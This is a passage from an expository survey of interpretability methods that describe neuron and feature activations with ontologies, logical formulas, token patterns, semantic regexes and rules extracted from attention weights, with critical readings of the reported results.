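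Nebel (1988) concluded that reasoning is intractable for any system with a non-trivial description language. Later designers avoided the problem by giving up different operators. OWL 2, the current version of the Web Ontology Language, includes a light profile called EL, which keeps "and" and "some" but drops "only", "or" and the general use of "not". It still allows statements that two classes share no members, so all six city axioms fit. Reasoning about classes in EL takes polynomial time. In the rich version, OWL 2 DL, the same task is complete for nondeterministic doubly exponential time, so the worst-case running time grows at least roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the ontology.

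These are worst cases, and a reasoner may do well on most real ontologies. Levesque and Brachman accept this, but object that nobody can characterise an average case. They think this uncertainty is tolerable for a mathematician but not for a robot that must act. An auditor who runs checks overnight is closer to the mathematician, but the features from a single layer of GPT-2 Small already make about 300 million pairs of descriptions to check. A reasoner can skip most of these comparisons by reusing earlier results, but even a few that never finish would leave gaps in the audit.

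### What the axioms leave open

OWL makes an open-world assumption, under which a statement that does not follow from the axioms may still be true. Databases usually assume the opposite, so a flight missing from the timetable is taken not to exist. Rector and colleagues call the open world the biggest hurdle for newcomers. Their students describe a Margherita as a pizza with some tomato topping and some mozzarella topping, and define a vegetarian pizza as one without meat or fish. The reasoner does not classify the Margherita as vegetarian, because nothing in its description rules out spicy beef. Adding a closure axiom, which states that the toppings are only tomato or mozzarella, fixes this.

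Explanations of features have the same gap. Let ActivatesF be the class of cities whose mention activates feature F. The claim that F fires on the capitals of Francophone countries could mean either or both of the following:

```
B           ⊑  ActivatesF      (F fires on all of them)
ActivatesF  ⊑  B               (F fires only on them)
```

The first line alone rules nothing out, as with the controlled English sentence about "p.m." In the tests by Huang and colleagues, precision corresponds to the first claim and recall to the second. Recall was lower, so the "only" claim was weaker for the neurons they studied. English labels usually leave this claim implicit.

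Even with both axioms, a reasoner could not yet derive that F ignores Lisbon. Suppose the ontology records that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal and that Portuguese is an official language there. Portugal could still have French as another official language, and Lisbon could also be the capital of a second country. Someone has to add that Lisbon is the capital only of Portugal, that Portuguese is Portugal's only official language, and that Portuguese is not French. The first two additions need the "only" operator, which the fast EL profile lacks.

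An "only" claim also doesn't imply that anything exists. Logically, a pizza with no toppings has only vegetable toppings. Likewise, a dead feature, which never fires, satisfies both "fires only on capitals" and "fires only on verbs." To be informative, the claim that a feature fires only on capitals needs a second statement that it does fire on some capitals.

A researcher has usually seen a feature's activations on only a limited sample of text, so closing the whole world, as a database does, would turn "nobody has tested this" into "the feature does not fire on this". Closing a single list can also make different concepts equivalent. *Closing Down the Open World* (Ontogenesis, 2011) describes an ontology of amino acids with an axiom that the 20 listed kinds are the only ones. A reasoner then infers that "large amino acid" and "aromatic amino acid" are equivalent, because the same listed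 kinds qualify for both. Two explanations of features could become equivalent in the same way, just because the ontology lists too few cities to tell them apart.

### Building and maintaining an ontology

Some practices from ontology engineering would help with feature explanations even without a reasoner. In OWL, every class has a web identifier separate from its readable label. Two laboratories could attach the same identifier to features in different models, and correcting the label would not break the link. An ontology can also carry a version identifier, so auditors can record which definition of "Francophone country" they used.

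Engineers also write competency questions, which they should be able to answer using the finished ontology. In *Discerning and Characterising Types of Competency Questions for Ontologies*, Keet and Khan (2024) collect 438 of them and distinguish five main types, including those that set an ontology's scope and those that validate its content. For features, a scoping question might be whether the ontology must separate capitals from other cities. A validating question might be "Which features fire on some Romance-speaking capitals but not all?" Writing such questions makes a team decide what its explanations are for before it writes thousands of them.

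The first difficulty is building the vocabulary. The lexicon of Lexpresso, a controlled English for an Australian defence research system, has over 20,000 word-forms, sorted by properties such as number, gender and type of verb, plus more than 41,000 entries for acronyms (Saulwick, 2014). Lexpresso serves one application, whereas a language model's features can concern anything in its training text, including fragments of code and foreign spelling. Cyc is a long-running attempt at a universal ontology, but a feature may still match no class that anyone thought to include.

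People also disagree about classes. Singapore is both a city and a country, so axiom 4 is false unless its author redefines one of the words. *Four Arguments Ontologists Never Finished*, from the data and ontology newsletter *Context and Chaos*, describes the same problem among four general-purpose ontologies. They differ in how they name things and which way their relations point, so querying across them is hard even when they share identifiers. If two laboratories described the same feature with different ontologies, a reasoner could compare the descriptions only after someone wrote axioms connecting the two vocabularies.

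Some classes may have no usable definition. Rector and colleagues warn that people, animals, universities and languages are almost impossible to define completely outside technical contexts. They advise describing such a class without defining it if the definition gets long or controversial. This is sensible for an ontology of pizzas, but the reasoner will then generally not place anything under the class, so somebody has to do it by hand. Many features stand for concepts at least as hard to define as a university. For those, the ontology would provide an identifier and perhaps a place in a hierarchy, but what the class covers would still depend on the examples that people or models attach to it.

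## Can neurons be described by logical formulas over named concepts?

One way to define what a term covers is to use data that people have already labelled. In some image collections, annotators have marked every pixel that belongs to a river, a car or a bed. The term "river" then covers exactly the pixels marked as river, and a program can compute what "river and not blue" covers without a judge model. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) uses such labels to describe neurons by logical formulas.

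### From activations to formulas

Mu and Andreas worked mainly on ResNet-18, a network that classifies photographs by scene, such as kitchen or street. They explained the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. For each image, a neuron in this layer has a coarse grid of activations, one for each region of the image. Their method has four steps.

1. Run the network on the labelled images and stretch each grid to the size of its image, so that every pixel has an activation.
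2. Set a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of all pixels exceed. The pixels above it form the neuron's mask.
3. Compare the mask with each of 1,105 named concepts, which include objects, parts, colours and types of scene. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.
4. Keep the ten best concepts, extend each with every other concept using AND, OR or NOT, and keep the ten best formulas. Repeat this up to a maximum length, counted in concepts.

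The last step is a beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each stage. An earlier method, Network Dissection, stops after step 3 and labels each neuron with a single concept.

One neuron in ResNet-18 was assigned the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". An invented example with ten pixels shows how such a formula can be the best match for a neuron. Suppose the neuron's mask contains pixels 1 to 4. Annotators marked pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6 as water, 3 and 7 as river, and 5, 6 and 8 as blue.

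| Formula | Pixels covered | In both | In either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| water OR river | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

Adding "river" brings in pixel 3, which is in the mask, but also pixel 7, which isn't. Excluding blue then removes only pixels 5 and 6, which aren't in the mask. The formula still misses pixel 4 and wrongly includes pixel 7.

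### What longer formulas added

Using up to ten concepts per neuron instead of one raised the mean IoU by 68 per cent, from 0.059 to 0.099. For one neuron that responds to sports grounds in general, the best single label was "bullring", a poor name with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula added pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, excluded football fields and railings, and reached 0.17.

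Even 0.099 is a low score. An IoU of *J* corresponds to an F1 score of 2*J*/(1 + *J*), which here gives 0.18. But the threshold limits the score. The mask contains only 0.5 per cent of all pixels, so if a concept covers 5 per cent of all pixels, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even when the whole mask lies within the concept. A low score may therefore mean that the formula is wrong, or that the neuron passes the threshold only on the clearest examples of the right concept.

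Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31 per cent fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 responded to things that look alike, though the words in their formulas were not obviously related. The remaining ten detected a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that isn't blue.

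Longer formulas also made the neurons look more specialised. With single concepts, only 42 per cent of the labels in use belonged to just one neuron, and 15 neurons shared the label "pool table". With ten concepts, every neuron had its own formula. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because there are so many ten-concept formulas that even a small difference between two neurons' masks can give them different formulas.

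### Shortcuts in a language model

The same method works on text if the basic concepts are properties of sentences. Mu and Andreas applied it to a recurrent network, an older design than today's language models. The network was trained for natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The basic concepts were whether a given word or part of speech occurs in either sentence, and how many words the two sentences share. They counted a neuron as active when its value was positive.

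Many formulas exposed crude shortcuts. One neuron fires when "man" is in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and pushes the network towards "contradiction". Another fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", and also pushes the network towards "contradiction".

The image classifier's predictions were more accurate when well-explained neurons were active (the correlation between a neuron's IoU and the network's accuracy was 0.31), but the language network's predictions were less accurate (the correlation was −0.60). Mu and Andreas argue that simple rules about words cannot solve the inference task, so a neuron that closely fits such a rule has probably learned a spurious pattern.

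They then used the formulas to construct inputs that cause errors. The network correctly judged that "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" implies "The ladies are cooking." When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts, the network answered "contradiction". In the image classifier, the neuron for water that isn't blue supports the class "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto", and several other classifiers made the same mistake. Pasting an igloo into an image of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room" only in ResNet-18.

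These cases are hand-picked, so they show that a formula can predict an error but not how often it will. They also involve changing the input, which affects many neurons at once, so they don't prove that the chosen neuron caused the error.

### A search that cannot miss the best formula

Beam search can discard a concept that scores poorly alone but would do well in combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU. With 1,198 concepts, three operators (AND, OR and AND NOT) and at most three concepts per formula, there are about 15 billion candidates, too many to compare with the neuron's mask pixel by pixel.

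The search avoids most of this work by calculating bounds. Suppose a mask contains 100 pixels, of which "table" covers 30 and "wood" covers 20. Without checking how the two overlap, a program can calculate that "table OR wood" covers between 30 and 50 pixels of the mask, and "table AND wood" at most 20. The union always includes the whole mask, so the IoU of "table AND wood" is at most 0.2. If the program has already found that another formula reaches at least 0.25, it can drop this one. For a formula that can still be extended, the program adds the most that further concepts could contribute. If the resulting bound is still too low, it drops the formula and all its extensions. The upper bounds are never too low, so the search never drops the best formula.

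The bounds are exact for pixels with one label, because two concepts can't share such a pixel. Pixels with several labels leave a range of possibilities. The program therefore starts with bounds that are quick to compute from totals for the whole dataset, refines the bounds of promising formulas image by image, and computes the exact IoU only at the end. In the hardest setting, it estimated bounds for about 128 million formulas per neuron and computed the exact IoU for 47 of them.

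La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 neurons from ResNet-18 with three sets of labels. They also used part of their bounds to speed up beam search. The table gives the mean time per neuron.

| Concepts | Labels overlap | Exact search | Original beam search | Beam search with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | no | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| 847 | no | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| 1,198 | yes | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

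Increasing the number of concepts from 25 to 847 multiplies the number of possible formulas by about 44,000, but the exact search took only about 1,100 times as long. Increasing it from 847 to 1,198 less than triples the number of formulas, but the search took 64 times as long. Overlap between labels therefore probably affects search time more than the number of concepts does. At the slowest rate, exact search would take 34 days to explain all 512 neurons one after another, compared with less than 18 hours for beam search with bounds. The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with the maximum formula length.

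The effect of the activation range is less clear. La Rosa and Gilpin tested a range wider than the top 0.5 per cent but give no run times for it. They report that the search can slow a lot when the best IoU is below 0.04, because many formulas then score about the same and the bounds cannot separate them.

With the overlapping labels, beam search and the exact search disagreed for 9 per cent of neurons in ResNet-18, and for 23 and 39 per cent in two other image classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet-161. With the wider range, tested only on DenseNet-161, they disagreed for 33 per cent. Among the DenseNet neurons where the searches disagreed, the exact search raised the mean IoU only slightly, from 0.039 to 0.041. Researchers usually call a neuron uninterpretable if its IoU is below 0.04. In 27 per cent of the DenseNet disagreements, the two formulas had the same IoU and differed only in how they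 connected the concepts.

In one such pair, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the two formulas cover the same pixels, but they make different predictions about such an image. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the exact search's formula because beam search's formula excludes a case that the data never tested. But the exact search's formula implies that the neuron would fire in that case, which is just as untested. Choosing between them would require testing the neuron on a new image of a ball pit in a dining room.

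The guarantee also covers only formulas that add one new concept at a time, which rules out "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)", however long the formula. And a formula is only the best for a particular set of labelled images.

### Concept induction

Concept induction needs only a list of the objects in each image, which avoids the laborious task of marking every pixel. The method comes from research on description logics, the logics behind most ontologies. Given an ontology and two sets of examples, a program searches for a class that contains the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

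*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) labelled the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a classifier for ten types of scene. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation, and the negative examples were those that produced at most 20 per cent. The researchers linked the objects in 1,370 images to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. A learner called ECII then proposed a label, either a single class or two classes joined by "and". ECII searches only expressions of a restricted form, as *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018) explains, whereas more general learners can take hours per run.

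The researchers tested each label on new images. For a neuron labelled "crosswalk", they searched Google Images for that word and ran the classifier on 186 of the results. The neuron activated for 165 of them (89 per cent), but for only 29 per cent of the images found with other neurons' labels. The researchers counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its images activated the neuron, and they confirmed the labels of 20 of the 64 neurons.

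The researchers ran a Mann–Whitney U test on held-out images for these 20 neurons. The test ranks all images by activation and checks whether the label's images rank higher than chance would explain. The result was significant at the 5 per cent level for 19 of the neurons, all except one labelled "building".

The threshold for counting a neuron as activated was probably low. According to the paper, an image had to reach 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, which is 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. But 91 per cent of the held-back crosswalk images counted as activating it, although their median activation was 4.13. These figures are consistent only if the threshold was much lower than stated, perhaps any value above zero.

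A neuron with a confirmed label can also fire mostly on images that don't fit the label. Suppose one image in 20 shows a crosswalk, and a neuron labelled "crosswalk" fires on 91 per cent of those and 29 per cent of the rest. Only about one in seven of the images that activate it will show a crosswalk. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) therefore proposes giving each label an error margin, based on how likely an image that activates the neuron is to fit the label.

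The tests on new images were still essential, because the learner's own score was almost useless for predicting whether a label would pass them. This score, called coverage, is the share of examples that the label sorts correctly, and it was above 0.96 for every neuron that activated at all. The label "plank and casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, but only 3 of 80 new images activated its neuron. Coverage is probably so high because negative examples greatly outnumber positive ones. With 5 positive and 995 negative examples, a label that fits no image would score 0.995.

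A follow-up paper, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), compared concept induction with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 as sources of labels. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to match neurons to a list of 20,000 common English words. GPT-4 received lists of the objects in the positive and negative images. Concept induction produced 19 distinct labels that passed both tests, GPT-4 produced 12 and CLIP-Dissect 5. The researchers conclude that concept induction did best. However, GPT-4 often gave several neurons the same label, and it explained more neurons than concept induction did, 25 compared with 19. Whether more varied labels are better depends on whether the neurons really differ.

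### What a high score means with a fixed list

All these methods build formulas from a list of named concepts, and the best-scoring formula can be odd. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the exact search returned "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool", with an IoU of 0.047. Beam search had found the more natural "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", with an IoU of 0.044.

The arithmetic of IoU favours such formulas. Suppose a formula shares *I* pixels with the mask and their union has *U* pixels. Joining another concept with OR adds *a* pixels from the mask and *b* pixels from outside it, so the score becomes (*I* + *a*)/(*U* + *b*). This is higher than before whenever

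*a*/*b* > *I*/*U*.

The lower the score, the easier it is to improve. When the score is 0.059, the mean for single concepts, adding a concept raises it if the neuron fires on as few as one in 18 of the added pixels. That is about 11 times the neuron's overall rate of one in 200, so the association may well be real, but it is weak evidence that the neuron detects pool tables.

An odd disjunction can mean that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, or to one thing that has no label. Mu and Andreas found a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and concluded from its images that it detects vertical rails, which the dataset doesn't label. This reading is plausible, but it needs its own test, because the IoU measures only how well the formula fits the labelled images. One test is whether the neuron responds to a barred gate but not to a cradle with solid sides, since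 the formula predicts the opposite.

A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful formula. One neuron in the language network had an IoU of 0.586, among the highest that Mu and Andreas report for single neurons, yet they call its function unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and rules out "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the hypothesis, so it probably covers most sentence pairs. A formula that covers every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so a neuron that fires on most inputs can score well with an uninformative formula.

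A longer list of concepts helps less than its size suggests. In the concept induction studies, the images connect to the two million Wikipedia classes only through the objects that annotators listed, so two classes that contain the same listed objects cannot be told apart. Many objects also appear together. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, prints the learner's 50 best answers for one neuron. They include table, floor, window, ceiling, picture and chair, which one would expect in almost any furnished room. Testing labels with a search engine adds another source of error. For example, a search for "edifice" returned pictures of a watch with that name.

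The choice of concept list can also determine which neurons seem explainable. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, replaced object concepts with measured properties of small image patches, such as edges and textures. They paired neurons from four classifiers with families of these properties and tested the resulting descriptions on held-out images. Of the 48,013 pairs they could test, 27 per cent passed. The rate was 65 per cent for edges but under 5 per cent for one family of brightness histograms. It averaged 40 per cent in middle layers and 12 per cent in deep ones. The researchers suggest that neurons in deeper layers are more selective and task-oriented. If so, many may respond to objects, for which a vocabulary of edges and textures has no terms.

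A missing explanation is therefore weak evidence about the model. Mu and Andreas warn that a concept absent from the labelled data can never appear in a formula, so someone looking for bias shouldn't take a concept's absence from the formulas as proof that the model hasn't learned it.

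## Can language-model features be described by patterns and rules?

No collection of text has labels for everything a language model might respond to, but a program can search for an exact word without labels because text already consists of separate symbols. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) described neurons by patterns of exact tokens. Later work added categories of meaning to such patterns, or read rules directly from a model's weights.

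### Patterns of exact tokens

Neuron to Graph starts from the 20 passages that activate a neuron most strongly.

1. Find the token with the highest activation, and keep only as much of the text before it as the neuron needs to reach half of that activation.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless one, to see which of them matter.
3. Have a small language model suggest substitutes for the tokens that matter, and keep those that still produce at least half the activation.
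4. Merge the results into a graph of activating tokens, the context tokens that must come before them, and gaps that any token can fill.

A program can match the graph against new text to predict when the neuron fires. Foote and colleagues built graphs for all the neurons in a small six-layer model. They built each graph from ten passages and tested it on the other ten. The average F1 score was 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. A plain list of every token that had activated the neuron did worse, with 0.53 and 0.27. The researchers attribute the decline to the more abstract concepts in later layers, which appear in too many forms for ten passages to cover.

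Graphs are easy to search and compare. The researchers looked for graphs in which the same token was both context and activating token, and found a neuron that fires on repeated sequences, apparently regardless of the tokens. However, its graph could list only the tokens from the examples. A language of exact tokens cannot express "any token that has occurred before", so a person had to notice the general rule.

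### Semantic regexes

The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues keep exact strings but add word forms and categories. The language has three basic components:

- A symbol matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word. `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches words related in meaning. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

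Four modifiers restrict or combine them:

- A context limits a pattern to a topic. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".
- A sequence puts one pattern directly after another. `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` matches "colored yellow".
- Alternation, written as a vertical bar, allows either of two patterns. `[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]` matches either conjunction.
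- A question mark makes a component optional. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

In their conference slides, Boggust and colleagues describe one feature as `@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`. The English description refers to journalistic verbs for covering or reporting events, which would include "reported", but all the activating passages on the slide contain a form of "cover".

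The researchers developed the language by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia, from several models and layers. They added a component if it captured a recurring pattern, let the language describe more features, and kept the language easy to understand. They stopped when they could describe every feature they had examined. This is a sensible way to find a vocabulary, but it doesn't estimate how many other features the language would fit. Because Neuronpedia pages mostly show when a feature fires, the components describe input text rather than a feature's effects.

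### Are they as accurate as English?

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with English descriptions written using two methods, that of Paulo and colleagues and the older one of Bills and colleagues. They used 100 features per layer from GPT-2 Small and from two sets of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the descriptions and acted as judge. It had to learn the semantic regex language from a short definition and four examples.

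The researchers scored the descriptions in six ways. For clarity, the judge writes texts that fit the description, and the score depends on whether they activate the feature more than random texts do. Detection tests whole passages and fuzzing tests marked words, as described earlier. Responsiveness and purity measure how well the judge's ratings separate activating passages from random ones. For faithfulness, the judge decides whether the description fits what the model writes when the researchers turn the feature up.

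The table gives the mean score for semantic regexes, followed by the mean for English descriptions written with the method of Paulo and colleagues.

| Metric | GPT-2 Small | Gemma, 16,000 features | Gemma, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.68 / 0.70 † | 0.57 / 0.59 † | 0.47 / 0.45 † |
| Detection | 0.81 / 0.86 † | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
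| Responsiveness | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.79 † |
| Purity | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.40 |

A dagger marks each result for which a statistical test ruled out a shortfall of more than 5 per cent (non-inferiority). The researchers showed non-inferiority for clarity on all three sets, for detection on GPT-2 and for responsiveness on the larger Gemma set. They did not show it for the other 13 combinations of measure and set, which include every result for fuzzing, purity and faithfulness.

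Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes perform on par with English, but their table supports this only for clarity. With more than a thousand features in each set, gaps of 0.11 to 0.19 in purity and faithfulness are far too large to be sampling noise. Even the GPT-2 detection result is borderline, since the rounded means differ by the whole margin. The averages on their results page, which cover a larger batch of GPT-2 results, show a detection gap of more than six percentage points. Semantic regexes beat the older English method on clarity for all three sets, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for two of them.

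The regexes may be too narrow. Narrowness hardly lowers a description's clarity score, because the judge only has to write some texts that activate the feature. It does lower scores on the tests that use existing passages, because the judge will reject activating passages that the description leaves out. But the language isn't necessarily the cause, because the examples and prompts also differed. GPT-4o-mini wrote each regex from the ten strongest examples and each of the better English descriptions from the 20 strongest.

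Another possible cause is that the judge misreads an unfamiliar notation, which the researchers say sometimes happens. They repeated part of the comparison with the stronger GPT-4o as both writer and judge. The gap in purity only fell from 0.13 to 0.12, so a weak judge is probably not the main cause.

### Length, consistency and depth

The median semantic regex was 41 characters long, compared with 139 for English descriptions from Paulo and colleagues' method and 55 for those from the older method. For a feature that fires on "54", the English description was 17 words long and suggested that the number might be a year or a time, while the regex was `[:symbol 54:]`. The older method's English descriptions were short too, but they were less accurate on most metrics.

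Boggust and colleagues also tested whether a method gives the same description when given a different sample of a feature's activating examples. They did this five times for each of five features per layer of GPT-2 Small. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 per cent for the older English method and 0.0 per cent for the newer one. Consistent descriptions help a program find duplicate features. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma both received the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, while their English labels differed.

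The test counts only identical wording as agreement, so two English paraphrases count as a disagreement. The regexes also differed about two thirds of the time. A program that searches for matching descriptions would therefore miss many duplicates.

Descriptions also became more complex in deeper layers. Across 1,000 features per layer, the average number of components rose in all three sets. Single-component descriptions became rarer, fields increasingly replaced lexemes, and sequences and alternations became more common. A typical simple description is `[:lexeme run:]`, while `[:symbol born:][:field location:][:field date:]` is more complex.

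This agrees with other evidence that later layers represent more abstract concepts, but the count measures a feature only indirectly, through its description. A feature that responds to several unrelated things also gets a long description, with many alternatives. A feature for a complex concept can look simple if the language has a short name for that concept. For example, `[:field irony:]` has only one component. Running the same count on the random models of Heap and colleagues would be a useful control.

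### Why attention heads produce rules

All the descriptions so far start from text that activates a unit. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the weights of attention heads instead. This works because the formula for attention can be rewritten in terms of features.

Let *x*ᵢ be the list of activations at position *i*, and let *t* be the current position. The head's output is

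*y* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *W*_V *x*ᵢ,  with *a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) and *s*ᵢ = *x*ₜᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *x*ᵢ.

The sums run over all positions up to *t*. The matrices *W*_Q, *W*_K and *W*_V are fixed after training. The weight *a*ᵢ is position *i*'s share of the head's attention, and it grows with *s*ᵢ.

A sparse autoencoder approximates each *x*ᵢ as a sum of input features, each with a direction *d* and a strength. A second autoencoder, trained on the head's outputs, finds output features. If *u* is the direction that detects one of these, substituting the sums into the formula gives two kinds of score:

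- value-score(*k*) = *d*ₖᵀ *W*_Vᵀ *u*. This is how much input feature *k* raises or lowers the output feature, if its position receives attention.
- attn-score(*q*, *k*) = *d*_qᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *d*ₖ. This is how strongly a position with feature *k* draws attention when the current position has feature *q*.

Both depend only on the weights, so a program can calculate them without running the model on any text. Let *v*ᵢ be the sum of the value scores of the features at position *i*, each multiplied by its strength. The output feature's strength, before any threshold, is then

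Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ / Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ).

Friedman and colleagues derive three kinds of rule from this. They illustrate the first two with a feature that makes the model more likely to write "English" after "speaks". The numbers below are invented. Suppose the text contains ten ordinary tokens, each with exp(*s*) = 1 and *v* = 0.

A skip-gram rule has the form "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English". If the text also mentions Vancouver, with exp(*s*) = 30 and *v* = 1, the output feature's strength is 30/(30 + 10) = 0.75, so the feature fires. The calculation doesn't depend on how many words separate "Vancouver" from "speaks", so the rule contains a gap.

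An absence rule has the form "[Montreal] ... speaks ↛ English". The token "Montreal" activates both the feature for Canadian cities and a feature for Montreal itself. Their attention scores add inside the exponential, so their effects multiply, say to 30 × 2 = 60. Their value scores also add, say to 1 − 2 = −1. If the text contains both Vancouver and Montreal, the result is (30 − 60)/(30 + 60 + 10) = −0.3, and the output feature stays off. Even if Montreal's value were zero, its share of the attention would lower the strength to 0.3, from 0.75 without Montreal.

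Counting rules arise when no single token takes most of the attention. Suppose each mention of Vancouver has exp(*s*) = 2. One, two and three mentions then give strengths of 0.17, 0.29 and 0.38, so a feature with a threshold of 0.3 fires only after the third. If Montreal has the same attention score and the opposite value, *n* mentions of Vancouver and *m* of Montreal give

2(*n* − *m*) / (2(*n* + *m*) + 10),

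which is positive only if Vancouver appears more often.

### How well the rules fit GPT-2

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small. For the heads' inputs they used public autoencoders with 24,576 features per layer, so each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of input features. To narrow these down, they took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 features at the current position with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how sensitive the output feature was to each pair on a small set of texts. The description of an output feature lists its highest-ranked pairs, joined by "or".

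Some features need only one pair of words. For example, the pair "If ... then" explains most of the behaviour of a first-layer feature that fires on "then" after an earlier "If". Other features have multiple pairs. One fires in texts about cars, and its pairs combine words like "vehicle" and "truck" with later words like "sober" and "cruise".

The researchers tested 100 features per head, predicting that a feature is active whenever one of its pairs occurs. They report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well. The fit gets worse in higher layers, where features also need more rules. They only plot the scores by layer, so the size of this decline is hard to state exactly.

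The test was also fairly easy. It compared a feature's strongest examples with an equal number of random examples on which the feature was inactive, and few of the random examples would resemble the real pattern. Precision can be much lower on ordinary data, as with the crosswalk neuron. If a feature is active at one position in a thousand, a list of rules that covers 90 per cent of active positions and 10 per cent of inactive ones has a precision of 0.9 on the balanced test but less than 0.01 on ordinary text. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision.

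At 100 rules per feature, a complete account of these heads would contain almost 30 million rules. A program could search that list, but it would be too long for a person to read. Many of the rules are near-duplicates, such as those for "vehicle" and "vehicles", so a language with lexemes and fields might shorten the list considerably.

The rules are also easiest to read in the first layer, where the input features correspond closely to tokens. In later layers, the input features themselves need descriptions. A researcher can use English labels, which brings back the problems of English, or substitute the rules from earlier layers, which makes the rules longer. Substitution also ignores the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

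### Absence rules are common, counting rules less clearly so

To find absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took each output feature's best pair and looked for a distractor, another input feature that draws more attention than the one in the pair but has a negative value score. Most of the output features had one, and distractors were more common in higher layers. For the first layer, the paper's abstract gives a figure of over a fourth, while its introduction gives over a third.

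One output feature fires at the end of web addresses that match the pattern "`://` ... com", unless the address contains "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so "twitter" hardly opposes the output feature directly. It probably suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from "://", because its attention score is higher (0.097 compared with 0.079).

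Another experiment tested distractors in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of passages that matched a feature's pattern. On average, each extra copy lowered the output feature's activation further. This is good evidence that the absence rules describe something the model computes. In ordinary text, however, only 5 to 25 per cent of the passages that matched a pattern also contained its distractor, so a description without the absence rule will usually still make the right prediction.

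The evidence for counting rules comes from only a few cases. In one, a first-layer feature tends to fire more strongly when "games" appears several times.

### What activating examples and weights leave out

A feature's strongest examples are a poor place to look for an absence rule. Passages that contain "twitter" barely activate the web-address feature, so a model that describes the feature from its strongest passages is unlikely to mention Twitter, however many of them it is shown. It would need passages that match the pattern but leave the feature inactive, and someone would have to know which ones to look for.

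Semantic regexes would have trouble expressing the rule anyway. They have no operators for "unless" or for counting, and they don't allow gaps between the parts of a sequence. The only workaround is to put ordinary English, such as "web addresses outside Twitter", in the context slot of the formal expression. Friedman and colleagues' rules allow gaps and exceptions but have no vocabulary of their own. In "[Canadian city] ... speaks", the bracketed text is a label for an input feature, and it may be wrong.

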